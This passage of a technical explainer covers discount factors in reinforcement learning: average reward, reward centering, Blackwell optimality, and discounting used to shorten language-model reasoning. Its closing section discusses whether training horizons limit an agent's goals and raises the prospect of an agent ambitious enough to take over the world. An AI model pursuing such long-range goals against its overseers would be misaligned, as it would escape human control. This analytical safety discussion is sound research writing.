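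The researchers then reversed the sign of all rewards once γᵗ fell below 5%, which takes about 300 steps at γ = 0.99. The reversed rewards hardly affected the discounted return, but ordinary PPO, which omits the factor γᵗ, learned from them at full weight. It now did much worse than the version with the factor in 10 of the 12 cases. Dropping the factor therefore seems to help when late situations resemble early ones and hurt when they call for different behaviour.

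*Understanding Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation for why implementations without the factor succeed, emphasising small approximation errors and the reuse of past experience.

### Attempts to restore the factor

*Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (Che, Vasan and Mahmood, 2023) gives an example where the usual update is always zero. The agent starts in state 1, alternates between two states forever, and must use the same policy in both. One action earns 1 point in state 1 and loses 1 point in state 2, and the other does the reverse. The agent visits both states equally often, so their contributions to the update cancel.

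With discounting, the first reward should decide the matter. At γ = 0.9, always choosing the action that earns a point in state 1 gives

1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53

and always choosing the other gives −0.53. The long-run average reward is zero for every policy, however, so an engineer who cared only about that average would lose nothing by the agent's failure to learn.

Multiplying each update by γᵗ fixes the problem in this task, but it adds noise and makes little use of late experience. Che and colleagues instead train an extra network to predict the average of γᵗ over all visits to a state, and weight the state's updates by that average. A state that appears both early and late keeps a moderate weight at every visit.

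The comparison used undiscounted return. On four simulated robot tasks, plain γᵗ made PPO worse, while the averaged weight matched ordinary PPO. The averaged weight was clearly better on two other control tasks. In both of these, the states where episodes begin differed considerably from the states the agent usually visited. The bias can be large only when there is such a difference, but the difference does not guarantee a large bias, at least within the training time used, because one of the four robot tasks had a similar difference and showed no gain.

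Thomas and colleagues propose changing the objective instead of correcting the update. Their "classical" objective is the average discounted value of the states the agent visits, and its gradient includes the policy's effect on those visits. At γ = 0 this objective is equivalent to the undiscounted return, because the value of each state is then its next reward. Following its gradient in the three-step example above would therefore lead the agent to choose A. However, they have made this work only with simple algorithms, and it is unclear how to add the learned value estimates that make modern methods effective. They also acknowledge that optimising the objective leads to unreasonable behaviour in some tasks.

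In typical policy gradient code, setting γ = 0.99 means that each action receives credit mainly for rewards over roughly the next hundred steps. Training with this setting does not necessarily maximise the return discounted at 0.99, or any other fixed objective. Treating 0.99 as the agent's time preference therefore assumes that the agent adopted an objective that its training may never have had.

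## Average reward: judging a policy by its long-run rate

For a task with no natural end, an engineer can judge a policy without a discount factor by the average reward it earns per step over a very long run. Researchers call this average the policy's gain. If one policy earns 1 point per step forever and another earns 2, both undiscounted totals are infinite and can't be used to rank the policies, but their gains are 1 and 2. A reward on the millionth step counts as much toward the gain as the same reward on the first.

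### Gain and differential value

In symbols, the gain is

g = (expected total reward over n steps)/n, as n grows without limit

Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B. The step out of A gives a reward of 0 and the step out of B gives a reward of 2, so the gain is 1 wherever the machine starts. Starting in B is still slightly better, because the first reward of 2 arrives one step sooner.

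The differential value v(s) measures this advantage. It is the total amount by which the rewards after starting in s exceed the gain. From A, the rewards differ from the gain by −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0, with a long-run average of −0.5. From B, the running total alternates between 1 and 0, with a long-run average of +0.5. These averages are the differential values of A and B.

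They satisfy the average-reward Bellman equation:

v(s) = expected value of [r − g + v(s′)]

The discounted version multiplies the next state's value by γ. This one leaves out γ and subtracts the gain from the reward instead. For A it gives 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and for B it gives 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The values 9.5 and 10.5 would satisfy it too, because the equation still holds when the same constant is added to every state's value. Only the differences between these values matter for choosing actions.

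### How the discount factor cancels out

The discounted values in the same cycle follow from V(A) = γV(B) and V(B) = 2 + γV(A):

V(A) = 2γ/(1−γ²) and V(B) = 2/(1−γ²)

The machine spends half its time in each state. The average of the two values is (1+γ)/(1−γ²), which equals exactly 1/(1−γ).

| γ | V(A) | V(B) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.47 | 10.53 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99.50 | 100.50 | 100 |

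Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, proved the general result, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) note in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. Take any policy whose long-run share of time in each state does not depend on where it started. Weight each state's discounted value by that share, and call the weighted average J. An agent that starts in a state drawn according to these shares expects a reward of g on its first step. After that step the shares are the same as before, so everything from then on is worth γJ. Hence J = g + γJ, which gives

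J = g/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by J gives the same order as ranking them by gain, whether γ is 0.99, 0.5 or 0.

Q-learning does not maximise the gain at every discount factor. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one choice, where going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and going right gives a reward of 2 on the fifth step. Suppose both routes take five steps to return to the choice. Going left then has a gain of 0.2 and going right a gain of 0.4. But going left has the higher discounted return whenever 1 exceeds 2γ⁴, or when γ is below about 0.84. With γ = 0.8, Q-learning therefore goes left every time and collects half the reward it could.

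At γ = 0.8, J is 1 for left and 2 for right. This ranking is correct because J weights each policy's discounted values by how often that policy visits each state. The policy that goes right spends much of its time close to the 2 points, where the discounted value is high. If both policies used the same fixed weights, left would rank higher, since its discounted value at this γ is at least as high from every state.

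### Is discounted control an optimisation problem?

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is incompatible with function approximation in endless tasks. Function approximation means using a neural network or another compact formula in place of a table. They start from the usual definition of a discounted-optimal policy, which is one whose value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Such a policy always exists when a table can hold any policy. A network can represent only some policies, and the optimal one may not be among them. The agent must then settle for the best policy it can represent, but one may be better than another in some states and worse in others, and the definition gives no way to choose between them.

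In the two-state task from Che and colleagues, the agent must use the same policy in both states. At γ = 0.9, one policy is worth 0.53 from state 1 and −0.53 from state 2, and the other policy's values are the reverse, so neither is better from both states.

Policies could be compared by a single number each, and the obvious candidate is a weighted average of a policy's discounted values. Naik and colleagues consider several choices of weights. Weighting states by how often the policy visits them gives the gain again, and so does letting γ approach 1. If the weights instead reflect where the agent starts, the result still depends on the discount factor, but they reject this choice because it gives "undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime". In an endless task, the agent may never return to its starting states.

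This last step can be challenged, because a fixed distribution of starting states restores an objective. Dewanto and Gallagher give this objective as the standard one for discounted policy gradients. If every run of the two-state task starts in state 1, the discounted objective ranks the first policy higher, while average reward leaves the two tied because both have a gain of zero. The title of the paper by Naik and colleagues is therefore too strong if it means that no discounted objective exists. They argue that the start-state objective measures the wrong thing.

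The strength of that case depends on the task. With γ = 0.99, the first 298 steps carry 95% of the weight. For a chemical plant whose controller acts once a minute, that is about the first five hours of operation, too short a period to judge a controller meant to run for years. The start-state objective makes more sense where discounting is part of the problem. Dewanto and Gallagher mention interest rates and a constant risk that something outside the agent's control ends the task. If that risk is 1% per step, the return discounted at 0.99 is the expected total reward.

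An algorithm may also fail to optimize its stated objective. For example, policy gradient code that omits the outer discount factor does not follow the gradient of the start-state objective.

### Learning the gain

Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, asked whether researchers discount "out of desire or necessity" and argued that it was neither. His algorithm, R-learning, adapts Q-learning to average reward. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for each action in each state, plus one number ḡ, its estimate of the gain. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, R-learning does two things:

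1. It moves Q(s,a) part of the way toward r − ḡ + max Q(s′), where max Q(s′) is the highest estimate in the new state.
2. If a now has the highest estimate in s, it moves ḡ part of the way toward r + max Q(s′) − Q(s,a).

The condition in the second step keeps exploratory actions, which often yield low rewards, from lowering the estimate of the gain. It also wastes data, so Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021) dropped it in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, where they combined R-learning with neural networks to decide when wireless sensors should send updates. An early survey, *Model-free Learning With Average Reward*, notes that R-learning seemed not to converge on some tasks, although several researchers still preferred it because average reward was closer to the problem they wanted to solve.

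A later method, RVI Q-learning, does have a convergence proof. In its simplest form, it subtracts the estimated value of one fixed state-action pair, called the reference, instead of a separate estimate of the gain. The engineer must choose the reference, and a pair that the agent visits often is a good choice, but it may be hard to know which pairs those are before the agent has learned the task.

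Differential Q-learning removes that choice. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, use a single error for both updates:

e = r − ḡ + max Q(s′) − Q(s,a)

new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + αe

new ḡ = ḡ + ηαe

where η sets how fast ḡ changes relative to the action estimates. In the two-state cycle there is only one action per state. Let every estimate start at 0, with α and η both 0.5, and let the machine start in A:

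| Step | Reward | Error e | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | ḡ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Out of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Out of B | 2 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 1.31 | 0.78 |

The estimates settle at 0.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for the gain. Both state values are 1 too high, but the difference between them is right.

Using e to update ḡ also makes the estimate steadier. Even after ḡ reached its correct value of 1, a running average of the rewards would still move it down after every 0 and up after every 2. With correct values for A and B, e is zero at both steps, because those values already account for the alternating rewards.

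Wan and colleagues prove that ḡ converges to the best possible gain if, among other conditions, the agent can reach every state from every other and keeps trying every action in every state. They tested the algorithm on a queue for ten servers. Customers offer 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and at each step the agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front. Accepting everyone whenever a server is free earns about 2.2 points per step, and the best policy earns close to 2.7. Over 80,000 steps, the agents' reward per step typically rose from about 2.2 to 2.6. Differential Q-learning did well with a wide range of settings. RVI Q-learning did as well with a good reference, but it learned slowly when the reference was a situation that rarely occurs, such as all ten servers being free.

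### Reward centering

The estimated gain is useful even to an engineer who keeps the discount factor. The discounted value of a state splits into three parts:

V(s) = g/(1−γ) + v(s) + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1

The first part is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which action is best. It is also by far the largest when γ is close to 1. In the two-state cycle at γ = 0.99, a network must learn the values 99.50 and 100.50, although only their difference of 1 matters. At γ = 0.999, it must learn 999.5 and 1,000.5.

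Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, remove the common part by subtracting ḡ from every reward before the ordinary discounted update:

new V(s) = V(s) + α[(r − ḡ) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The values in the cycle then stay near −0.5 and +0.5 at any high discount factor. The simplest way to estimate ḡ is to average the observed rewards, but this fails when the agent gathers data with one policy to learn about another. In a test on a row of seven states, the policy of interest had a gain of 0.25, but the policy collecting the data favoured the end with the higher reward, and the average approached 0.5. An error of k in ḡ shifts every value by k/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 this error of nearly 0.25 shifts every value by nearly 25. Updating ḡ with the learning error, as in differential Q-learning, gave an estimate much closer to 0.25.

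Naik and colleagues ran Q-learning on the server queue with and without centering, 50 times for each discount factor. The table gives the size of the learned values at the end of the runs, for states the agent visited.

| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.5 |

The uncentered values up to γ = 0.99 are close to what a gain of about 2.6 implies. At 0.999, that gain implies values near 2,600, but the agent's estimates had apparently reached only about half that when training stopped. Without centering, the agent performed worse at high discount factors. Centering prevented this decline, and over a wide range of settings performance kept improving all the way to γ = 1.

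Centering also makes learning insensitive to a constant added to every reward. Adding 8 to every reward, or subtracting 8, does not change which policy is best in an endless task, but it greatly changed how fast ordinary Q-learning learned. With centering, the learning curves were nearly the same with or without the shift. Naik and colleagues found similar patterns in three other control tasks, two of which they also tested with neural networks. In one of them, catching falling fruit, ordinary Q-learning performed well with high discount factors until the researchers subtracted 2 from every reward.

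*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) extends the evidence to larger problems. In simulated robot tasks and Atari games without episodes, centering improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested. Average improvements in the robot tasks ranged from about 9% to 158%.

These results weaken one practical reason for a low discount factor, because some of the trouble near γ = 1 comes from a large constant that an algorithm can estimate separately. The noise in distant rewards remains, and the changing estimate of ḡ can add to it. Naik and colleagues suggest that centering would make it easy to raise γ during training, since the agent could immediately recompute the constant for the new discount factor, but they have not yet built such an algorithm.

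### Why most researchers still discount

Dewanto and Gallagher argue for average reward in tasks where the agent keeps returning to every state. It has no discount factor to tune, and it is close to how researchers usually score agents, since total reward over a fixed number of steps is proportional to the average. In their grid-navigation experiment, Q-learning converged slowly with a high γ and settled on worse policies when γ was below about 0.83. They also explain why discounting is easier to work with.

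One reason is that the average-reward update is not a contraction. In the two-state cycle with the correct gain of 1, suppose both values start at 0 and are replaced with their targets at the same time. They become −1 and +1, then return to 0 and 0, and keep alternating. Moving only halfway to the target fixes this example, but proofs for the general case are harder than for discounted learning. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) shows that the data needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

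Average-reward algorithms also usually need every state to stay reachable. Suppose an agent can go through one of two one-way doors, one leading to a room that gives 1 point per step and the other to a room that gives 3. The gain depends on the room, so a single estimate ḡ cannot be right in both. Discounted values are well defined even when some states become unreachable. Two papers from 2026 address such tasks. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPS* adjusts the policy directly, and *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* breaks the task into a hierarchy of parts.

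An agent's goal can create states it can't return to, even when its environment does not. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, train agents on goals written in formal logic, which require the agent to remember what it has already done. A robot that can always walk back to where it was may still be unable to return its memory to an earlier state. The researchers consider only goals that can still be met after any finite run of mistakes, and they build the memory so that every combination of place and memory stays reachable. Differential Q-learning then reliably found optimal policies in a single unbroken run, including in cases where earlier methods failed.

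Slow mixing makes the gain hard to estimate even when every state is reachable. If an environment alternates between good and bad periods of about 10,000 steps, with a reward of 2 per step in good periods and 0 in bad ones, the gain is 1, but a sample of 1,000 steps will usually give an estimate of 2 or 0. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes a related problem for algorithms that improve a policy in small, controlled steps. Changing the policy alters how often the agent visits each state, and the standard discounted analysis bounds this effect in terms of γ, but the bound becomes useless as γ approaches 1. Agnihotri replaces it with a bound based on how fast the environment mixes, and uses that in an algorithm that maximises average reward while keeping the averages of other quantities, such as safety violations, below set limits.

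Many tasks have episodes, and the gain can be meaningless for them. If an episode ends in a final state that gives zero reward forever, every policy has a gain of zero. Reward centering can also remove the agent's reason to finish an episode. If a maze gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent gets out, subtracting the average of −1 makes every reward zero.

Dewanto and Gallagher's remedy is to treat the episodes as one endless task, adding a step with no reward that returns the agent to the start. This changes what the agent optimises. For the corridor robot, going left earns 3 points every two steps, or 1.5 per step, and going right earns 10 points every six steps, or about 1.67, so right is still slightly better. If the left exit gave 4 points, the robot would earn more per step by going left, although each episode would return 4 points instead of 10. Average reward gives early and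 late rewards equal weight, but it still favours speed when finishing early lets the agent start again.

Finally, one-time rewards and losses don't affect the gain. A bonus of 1,000 points at the start adds 1,000/n to the average over n steps, which approaches zero as n grows. A policy that maximises the gain would accept a single loss of a million points to raise its income from 1 to 1.001 points per step, although it would need a billion steps to recover the loss. At γ = 0.99, the same raise is worth 0.1 points. Two policies can also have the same gain even if one wrecks expensive equipment on its first day, so researchers have developed finer criteria to break such ties.

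## Blackwell optimality: policies that stay best as the discount factor approaches one

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962. Like the average-reward criterion, Blackwell optimality does not require the engineer to choose a discount factor, but it also counts one-time gains and losses, so it can distinguish between policies with the same average reward.

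Suppose an agent must choose one of three policies at the start of an endless task. Policy A earns 1 point per step. Policy B earns nothing for ten steps, then 1.2 points per step for ever. Policy C waits 1,000 steps before earning the same 1.2. Their discounted returns are

A = 1/(1−γ)

B = 1.2γ¹⁰/(1−γ)

C = 1.2γ¹⁰⁰⁰/(1−γ)

| γ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 108.5 | 0.0 |
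| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,188 | 441 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 11,988 | 10,858 |

B beats A when γ¹⁰ exceeds 1/1.2, that is, when γ is above about 0.982. C beats A when γ is above about 0.99982, but it never beats B, because B reaches the same income 990 steps sooner. B and C have the same average reward, a gain of 1.2, but only B is Blackwell optimal. As γ approaches 1, B's lead over C approaches 1,188 points, the income that C misses during its extra 990 steps of waiting.

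The Blackwell threshold is the discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. In this example it is about 0.982, an effective horizon of 55 steps.

### Why such a policy exists

Every task with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline a proof:

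1. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equations are a set of linear equations, one per state, with γ in their coefficients. Solving them gives each state's value as one polynomial in γ divided by another.
2. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also a ratio of polynomials. Unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many discount factors.
3. Some policy with one fixed action per state is always optimal, and there are finitely many of these. All the pairs together therefore have finitely many crossing points.
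4. Above the last crossing point before 1, no two policies change places in any state. A policy that is optimal at one discount factor in this range is optimal at all of them.

For A and B, the difference is (1.2γ¹⁰ − 1)/(1−γ), which is zero only once between 0 and 1.

The proof fails if there are infinitely many states. Suppose an agent can wait any number of steps, and stopping after k steps earns it 1 − 1/k points per step from then on. The best waiting time is about 10 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 100 at γ = 0.9999. It keeps growing as γ approaches 1, so no single policy is best for all discount factors close to 1.

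Pitera and Stettner (2026) explain in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that the theorem also changes for an agent that cares about risk as well as expected return. Discounting makes later rewards smaller and therefore less risky, so such an agent may prefer different actions in the same state at different times. A weaker result still holds in the tasks they study. If γ is close enough to 1, the rule the agent follows at any given step would maximise its risk-adjusted long-run average reward if it followed that rule for ever.

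### Veinott's ladder

In 1969 Arthur Veinott placed average reward and Blackwell optimality at the two ends of a series of increasingly strict criteria. When γ is close to 1, the value of a policy from a given state can be written as

V = g/(1−γ) + v + c₁(1−γ) + c₂(1−γ)² + …

where g is the gain and v is the differential value, also called the bias. Near γ = 1, a difference in an earlier term outweighs any differences in later ones. Policies can therefore be ranked like words in a dictionary, by the first term in which they differ.

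Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, number the optimality criteria by d, the highest power of 1−γ that each one takes into account. Average-reward optimality has d = −1 and bias optimality has d = 0, while Blackwell optimality takes every power into account.

B and C have the same first term, 1.2/(1−γ), but their biases are −12 and −1,200, so bias optimality is enough to choose B. Some policies tie on both gain and bias. Suppose policy D receives one point immediately and policy E receives one point a step later, with no other rewards. Both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 1. E's discounted return is γ, or 1 − (1−γ), so its coefficient on 1−γ is −1, while D's is 0.

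| Criterion | What it adds to the comparison | Example of policies it separates |
|---|---|---|
| d = −1 | Gain | A from B |
| d = 0 | Bias | B from C |
| d = 1 | The coefficient c₁ | D from E |
| Blackwell | All later coefficients | Any two whose values differ near γ = 1 |

Veinott proved that in a task with n states, a policy that is optimal at d = n−2 is already Blackwell optimal. D and E need three states, so the comparison ends at d = 1. If nothing in the task is random, far fewer terms may be enough. Gaubert and colleagues show that if the rewards are also limited in size, the number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of states.

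Bias optimality alone would break many ties between policies in practice. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* outlines a way to approximate it by constructing a modified task whose highest-gain policies should be nearly bias optimal in the original task.

### How close to 1 the threshold can be

An engineer who knew the Blackwell threshold could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving an ordinary discounted problem with any γ above it. The direct methods are much more complicated. Grand-Clément and Petrik found two and knew of no public implementation of either.

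But the threshold depends on the task. Without B, the choice is between A and C, and the threshold rises from 0.982 to 0.99982, which corresponds to a horizon of about 5,500 steps instead of 55. Setting γ = 0.999 therefore gives the Blackwell-optimal policy only when B is available. A smaller difference in reward also raises the threshold. If B's later income were 1.000001 instead of 1.2, B would beat A only when γ was within one ten-millionth of 1.

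Checking that a policy stays optimal over a range of high discount factors is not enough to locate the threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three options:

- The first pays 1 point immediately.
- The second pays nothing at first, then 6 points, then −8, so its return is 6γ − 8γ².
- The third pays nothing at first, then 8/3 points, then −16/9, so its return is (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

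The first option is optimal up to γ = 1/4 and again from γ = 1/2 upward, and the second is better in between. At γ = 3/4 the third option also returns 1 point, so an algorithm run at that value might choose it. The third option is not Blackwell optimal, because its return falls to 8/9 as γ approaches 1. The threshold is therefore 3/4, even though the Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal from 1/2 upward. Earlier papers, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often missed this distinction.

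Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that, for any chosen discount factors, there is a task where the best policy switches back and forth between two policies at those values. So an engineer who finds that the same policy is best at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 still can't be sure that it is Blackwell optimal.

A general limit on the threshold is possible if the numbers in the task have limited precision. Suppose there are n states, the rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. The crossing points are then roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and so is 1. Two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close together. Using this fact, Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that

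1 − threshold > 1/[2N^(N/2+2) × (L+1)^N]

where N = 2n − 1 and L = 2nW × M²ⁿ × 4ⁿ. This was the first bound to let engineers compute Blackwell-optimal policies from discounted problems without assumptions about how the states connect.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, obtain a much better bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. In terms of the effective horizon, their result is

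horizon at the threshold ≤ 1 + 4WMⁿ⁻¹K

where K is the number of ways to choose half of n+1 objects, rounding the half down. The table applies three successive bounds to a task with 10 states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and probabilities in multiples of 0.1.

| Bound | The threshold is below 1 by at least |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) | About 10⁻⁵³⁴ |
| Gaubert and colleagues (2025) | About 10⁻²⁹ |
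| Allamigeon and colleagues (2026) | About 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the first two discount factors round to 1. The third doesn't, but its effective horizon is nearly two trillion steps, and common algorithms take longer to run as the horizon grows.

Some thresholds really are this high, so better proofs cannot remove this problem. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a task that works like a lottery. The agent can do nothing, or it can give up 1 point to try to pass through a chain of states. In the 10-state version, it must succeed nine times in a row, with a 10% chance each time, and any failure sends it back to the start. At the end of the chain, it receives 1 point per step forever.

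Each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, so it is worth a point only if receiving 1 point per step forever is worth about a billion points. The threshold is therefore about 10⁻⁹ below 1. For tasks of this size, the worst possible threshold corresponds to a horizon between one billion and two trillion steps.

Such cases may be rare in practice. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, study two-player games with no randomness in the moves. The rewards may be the worst possible, but small random noise is then added to them. Variants of policy iteration, a standard algorithm, solve these games in an expected time that grows only polynomially with their size. This result doesn't cover tasks with random transitions, such as the lottery. For those, earlier researchers proved that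 policy iteration can remain slow even with the noise.

### What a learner can identify from data

All these bounds assume that the engineer knows the task exactly. A learner has only estimates, and a tiny change in a reward can move the threshold abruptly, so the learner can't simply estimate the threshold and choose a higher discount factor.

*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with two policies. The first earns 2 points per step in the long run and can collect 3 points at the start. The second earns 2 + θ per step, where θ is unknown and close to zero. If θ is positive, the second policy has the higher gain. If θ is exactly zero, the gains are equal and the early reward makes the first policy better. No finite number of noisy measurements can establish that θ is exactly zero, although they can show that it is nonzero.

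A learner can still make a good guess using Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, which treats actions as tied when their estimated values differ by less than a small tolerance, then chooses between them using the next criterion in the sequence from average reward to Blackwell optimality. The tolerance shrinks as data accumulates, but slowly enough that random error is unlikely to break a real tie. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy approaches zero for every criterion in the sequence.

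Boone and Tuynman ask when a learner can stop after a finite time and guarantee, with a chosen confidence, that its policy is optimal. They prove that, in tasks where the agent can get from any state to any other, the learner can do this only if exactly one policy is Bellman optimal. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other action in any state would do better according to the average-reward Bellman equation.

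The condition is the same for every criterion on the ladder, so a learner that can certify that a policy has the highest gain can also certify that it is Blackwell optimal. If two policies are Bellman optimal, the learner can certify neither, because an undetectably small change in the task could make either one the only policy with the highest gain.

### Reasoning models: accuracy first, then length

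*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies Blackwell optimality to language models that write out their reasoning and earn 1 point for a correct final answer. With the usual γ = 1, the models have no incentive to be brief.

With γ below 1, a correct response of τ tokens earns γ^(τ−1), which is close to 1 − (τ−1)(1−γ) when γ is near 1. Averaging over responses gives

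discounted return = p − p(L−1)(1−γ) + remainder

where p is the model's accuracy and L is the average length of its correct responses. If H is the maximum length, the remainder is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)² in size.

As γ approaches 1, length matters only between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, in any fixed set of policies, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses on average. On Veinott's ladder, accuracy corresponds to d = 0 and length to d = 1, as in the choice between D and E. Incorrect responses earn nothing at any length, so discounting does not directly reward shortening them.

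If γ is too low, training may favour a less accurate policy because it uses fewer tokens. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time and always uses 1,000 tokens, while another is right 79% of the time and always uses 500. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted return only when γ is above about 0.999975, a horizon of roughly 40,000 tokens. At γ = 0.9999, its return is 0.72 and the other policy's is 0.75, so training favours the less accurate one. This may partly explain why Ma and colleagues' models completed fewer tasks at γ = 0.95.

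Ayoub and colleagues trained models with GRPO and made several changes to keep responses from becoming too brief. They discounted only the reward for correctness and left the separate formatting reward at full weight. When computing the discount, they counted only the reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response reduced accuracy by 0.5% to 1% on grade-school problems, and models sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, since it could otherwise learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. When shorter responses would have given the discounted models noticeably less training data, the researchers adjusted the number of responses to compensate.

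They tuned the other settings for the undiscounted model, then tried several discount factors. Among those that made the model at least as accurate as the undiscounted one on the training problems, they kept the one that gave the shortest responses. They did not calculate the Blackwell threshold for these models.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt and the average response length in tokens. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems, and the other tests are harder. The results for GSM8K and MATH are averages over three training runs with ten evaluations each, and the others are averages over five evaluations per model.

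| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Length, γ = 1 | Length, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9 | 81.1 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
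| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5 | 29.9 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 59.5 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2 | 27.4 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1 | 34.8 | 798 | 684 |

Responses became shorter in all 12 comparisons, by 13% to 43%, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The large gains in accuracy are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there amounts to fewer than two more correct answers. The theorem doesn't predict such gains either, since the undiscounted model is already supposed to maximise accuracy.

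In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower discount factors reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy, as expected when γ falls below the threshold. The experiments can't establish that γ was above the threshold for the models in the table, because the theorem describes the best policy in a set and training may not find that policy. They do show that a discount factor chosen by trial and error can remove many unnecessary tokens with little or no loss of accuracy.

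### No particular rate of impatience

A Blackwell-optimal policy is best for every time preference δ between the threshold and 1, so an agent that follows one doesn't reveal its exact rate of impatience. If an agent chooses B over A and C, we can infer only that its δ is at least about 0.982.

Choosing D over E, which pays the same single point one step later, doesn't by itself show impatience, because an agent with δ = 1 is indifferent between them and could also choose D. If E paid any more than 1 point, such as 1.001, the Blackwell-optimal policy would be to wait for it. An agent with a fixed δ below 1 would refuse to wait if the increase were small enough. The criterion therefore favours earlier rewards only to break exact ties, which is a weaker preference than any constant rate of impatience.

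## Does the training discount factor fix what the agent cares about?

An engineer who trained an agent with γ = 0.99 might conclude that it has no interest in anything more than about a hundred steps ahead. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Training used a discount factor γ.
2. So training favoured only behaviour that pays off within about 1/(1−γ) steps.
3. A trained agent values what its training favoured.
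4. So the agent does not care about anything that happens later.

If this were sound, developers could limit the reach of an agent's motives by setting one number.

A more cautious argument of the same type starts from the length of training episodes. Rohin Shah, who heads work on the alignment and safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, made it in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Shah expects developers to use reinforcement learning episodes lasting a week or a month at most. His default prediction is therefore an agent that wants a high score at the end of the week, which is far from the kind of ambition that would lead it to take over the world. He accepts that habits learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones.

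The first line of the four-step argument is often false. Agent57 trained with a range of discount factors, and ordinary policy gradient code does not maximise the return discounted at its own γ. But even if an agent had a single γ and its training did maximise the return discounted at that γ, the conclusion would not follow.

### Immediate rewards for distant results

Training can still favour waiting for a large enough reward beyond the effective horizon, because the horizon is not a cut-off. A more serious problem is that a reward can arrive long before the result it is meant to encourage.

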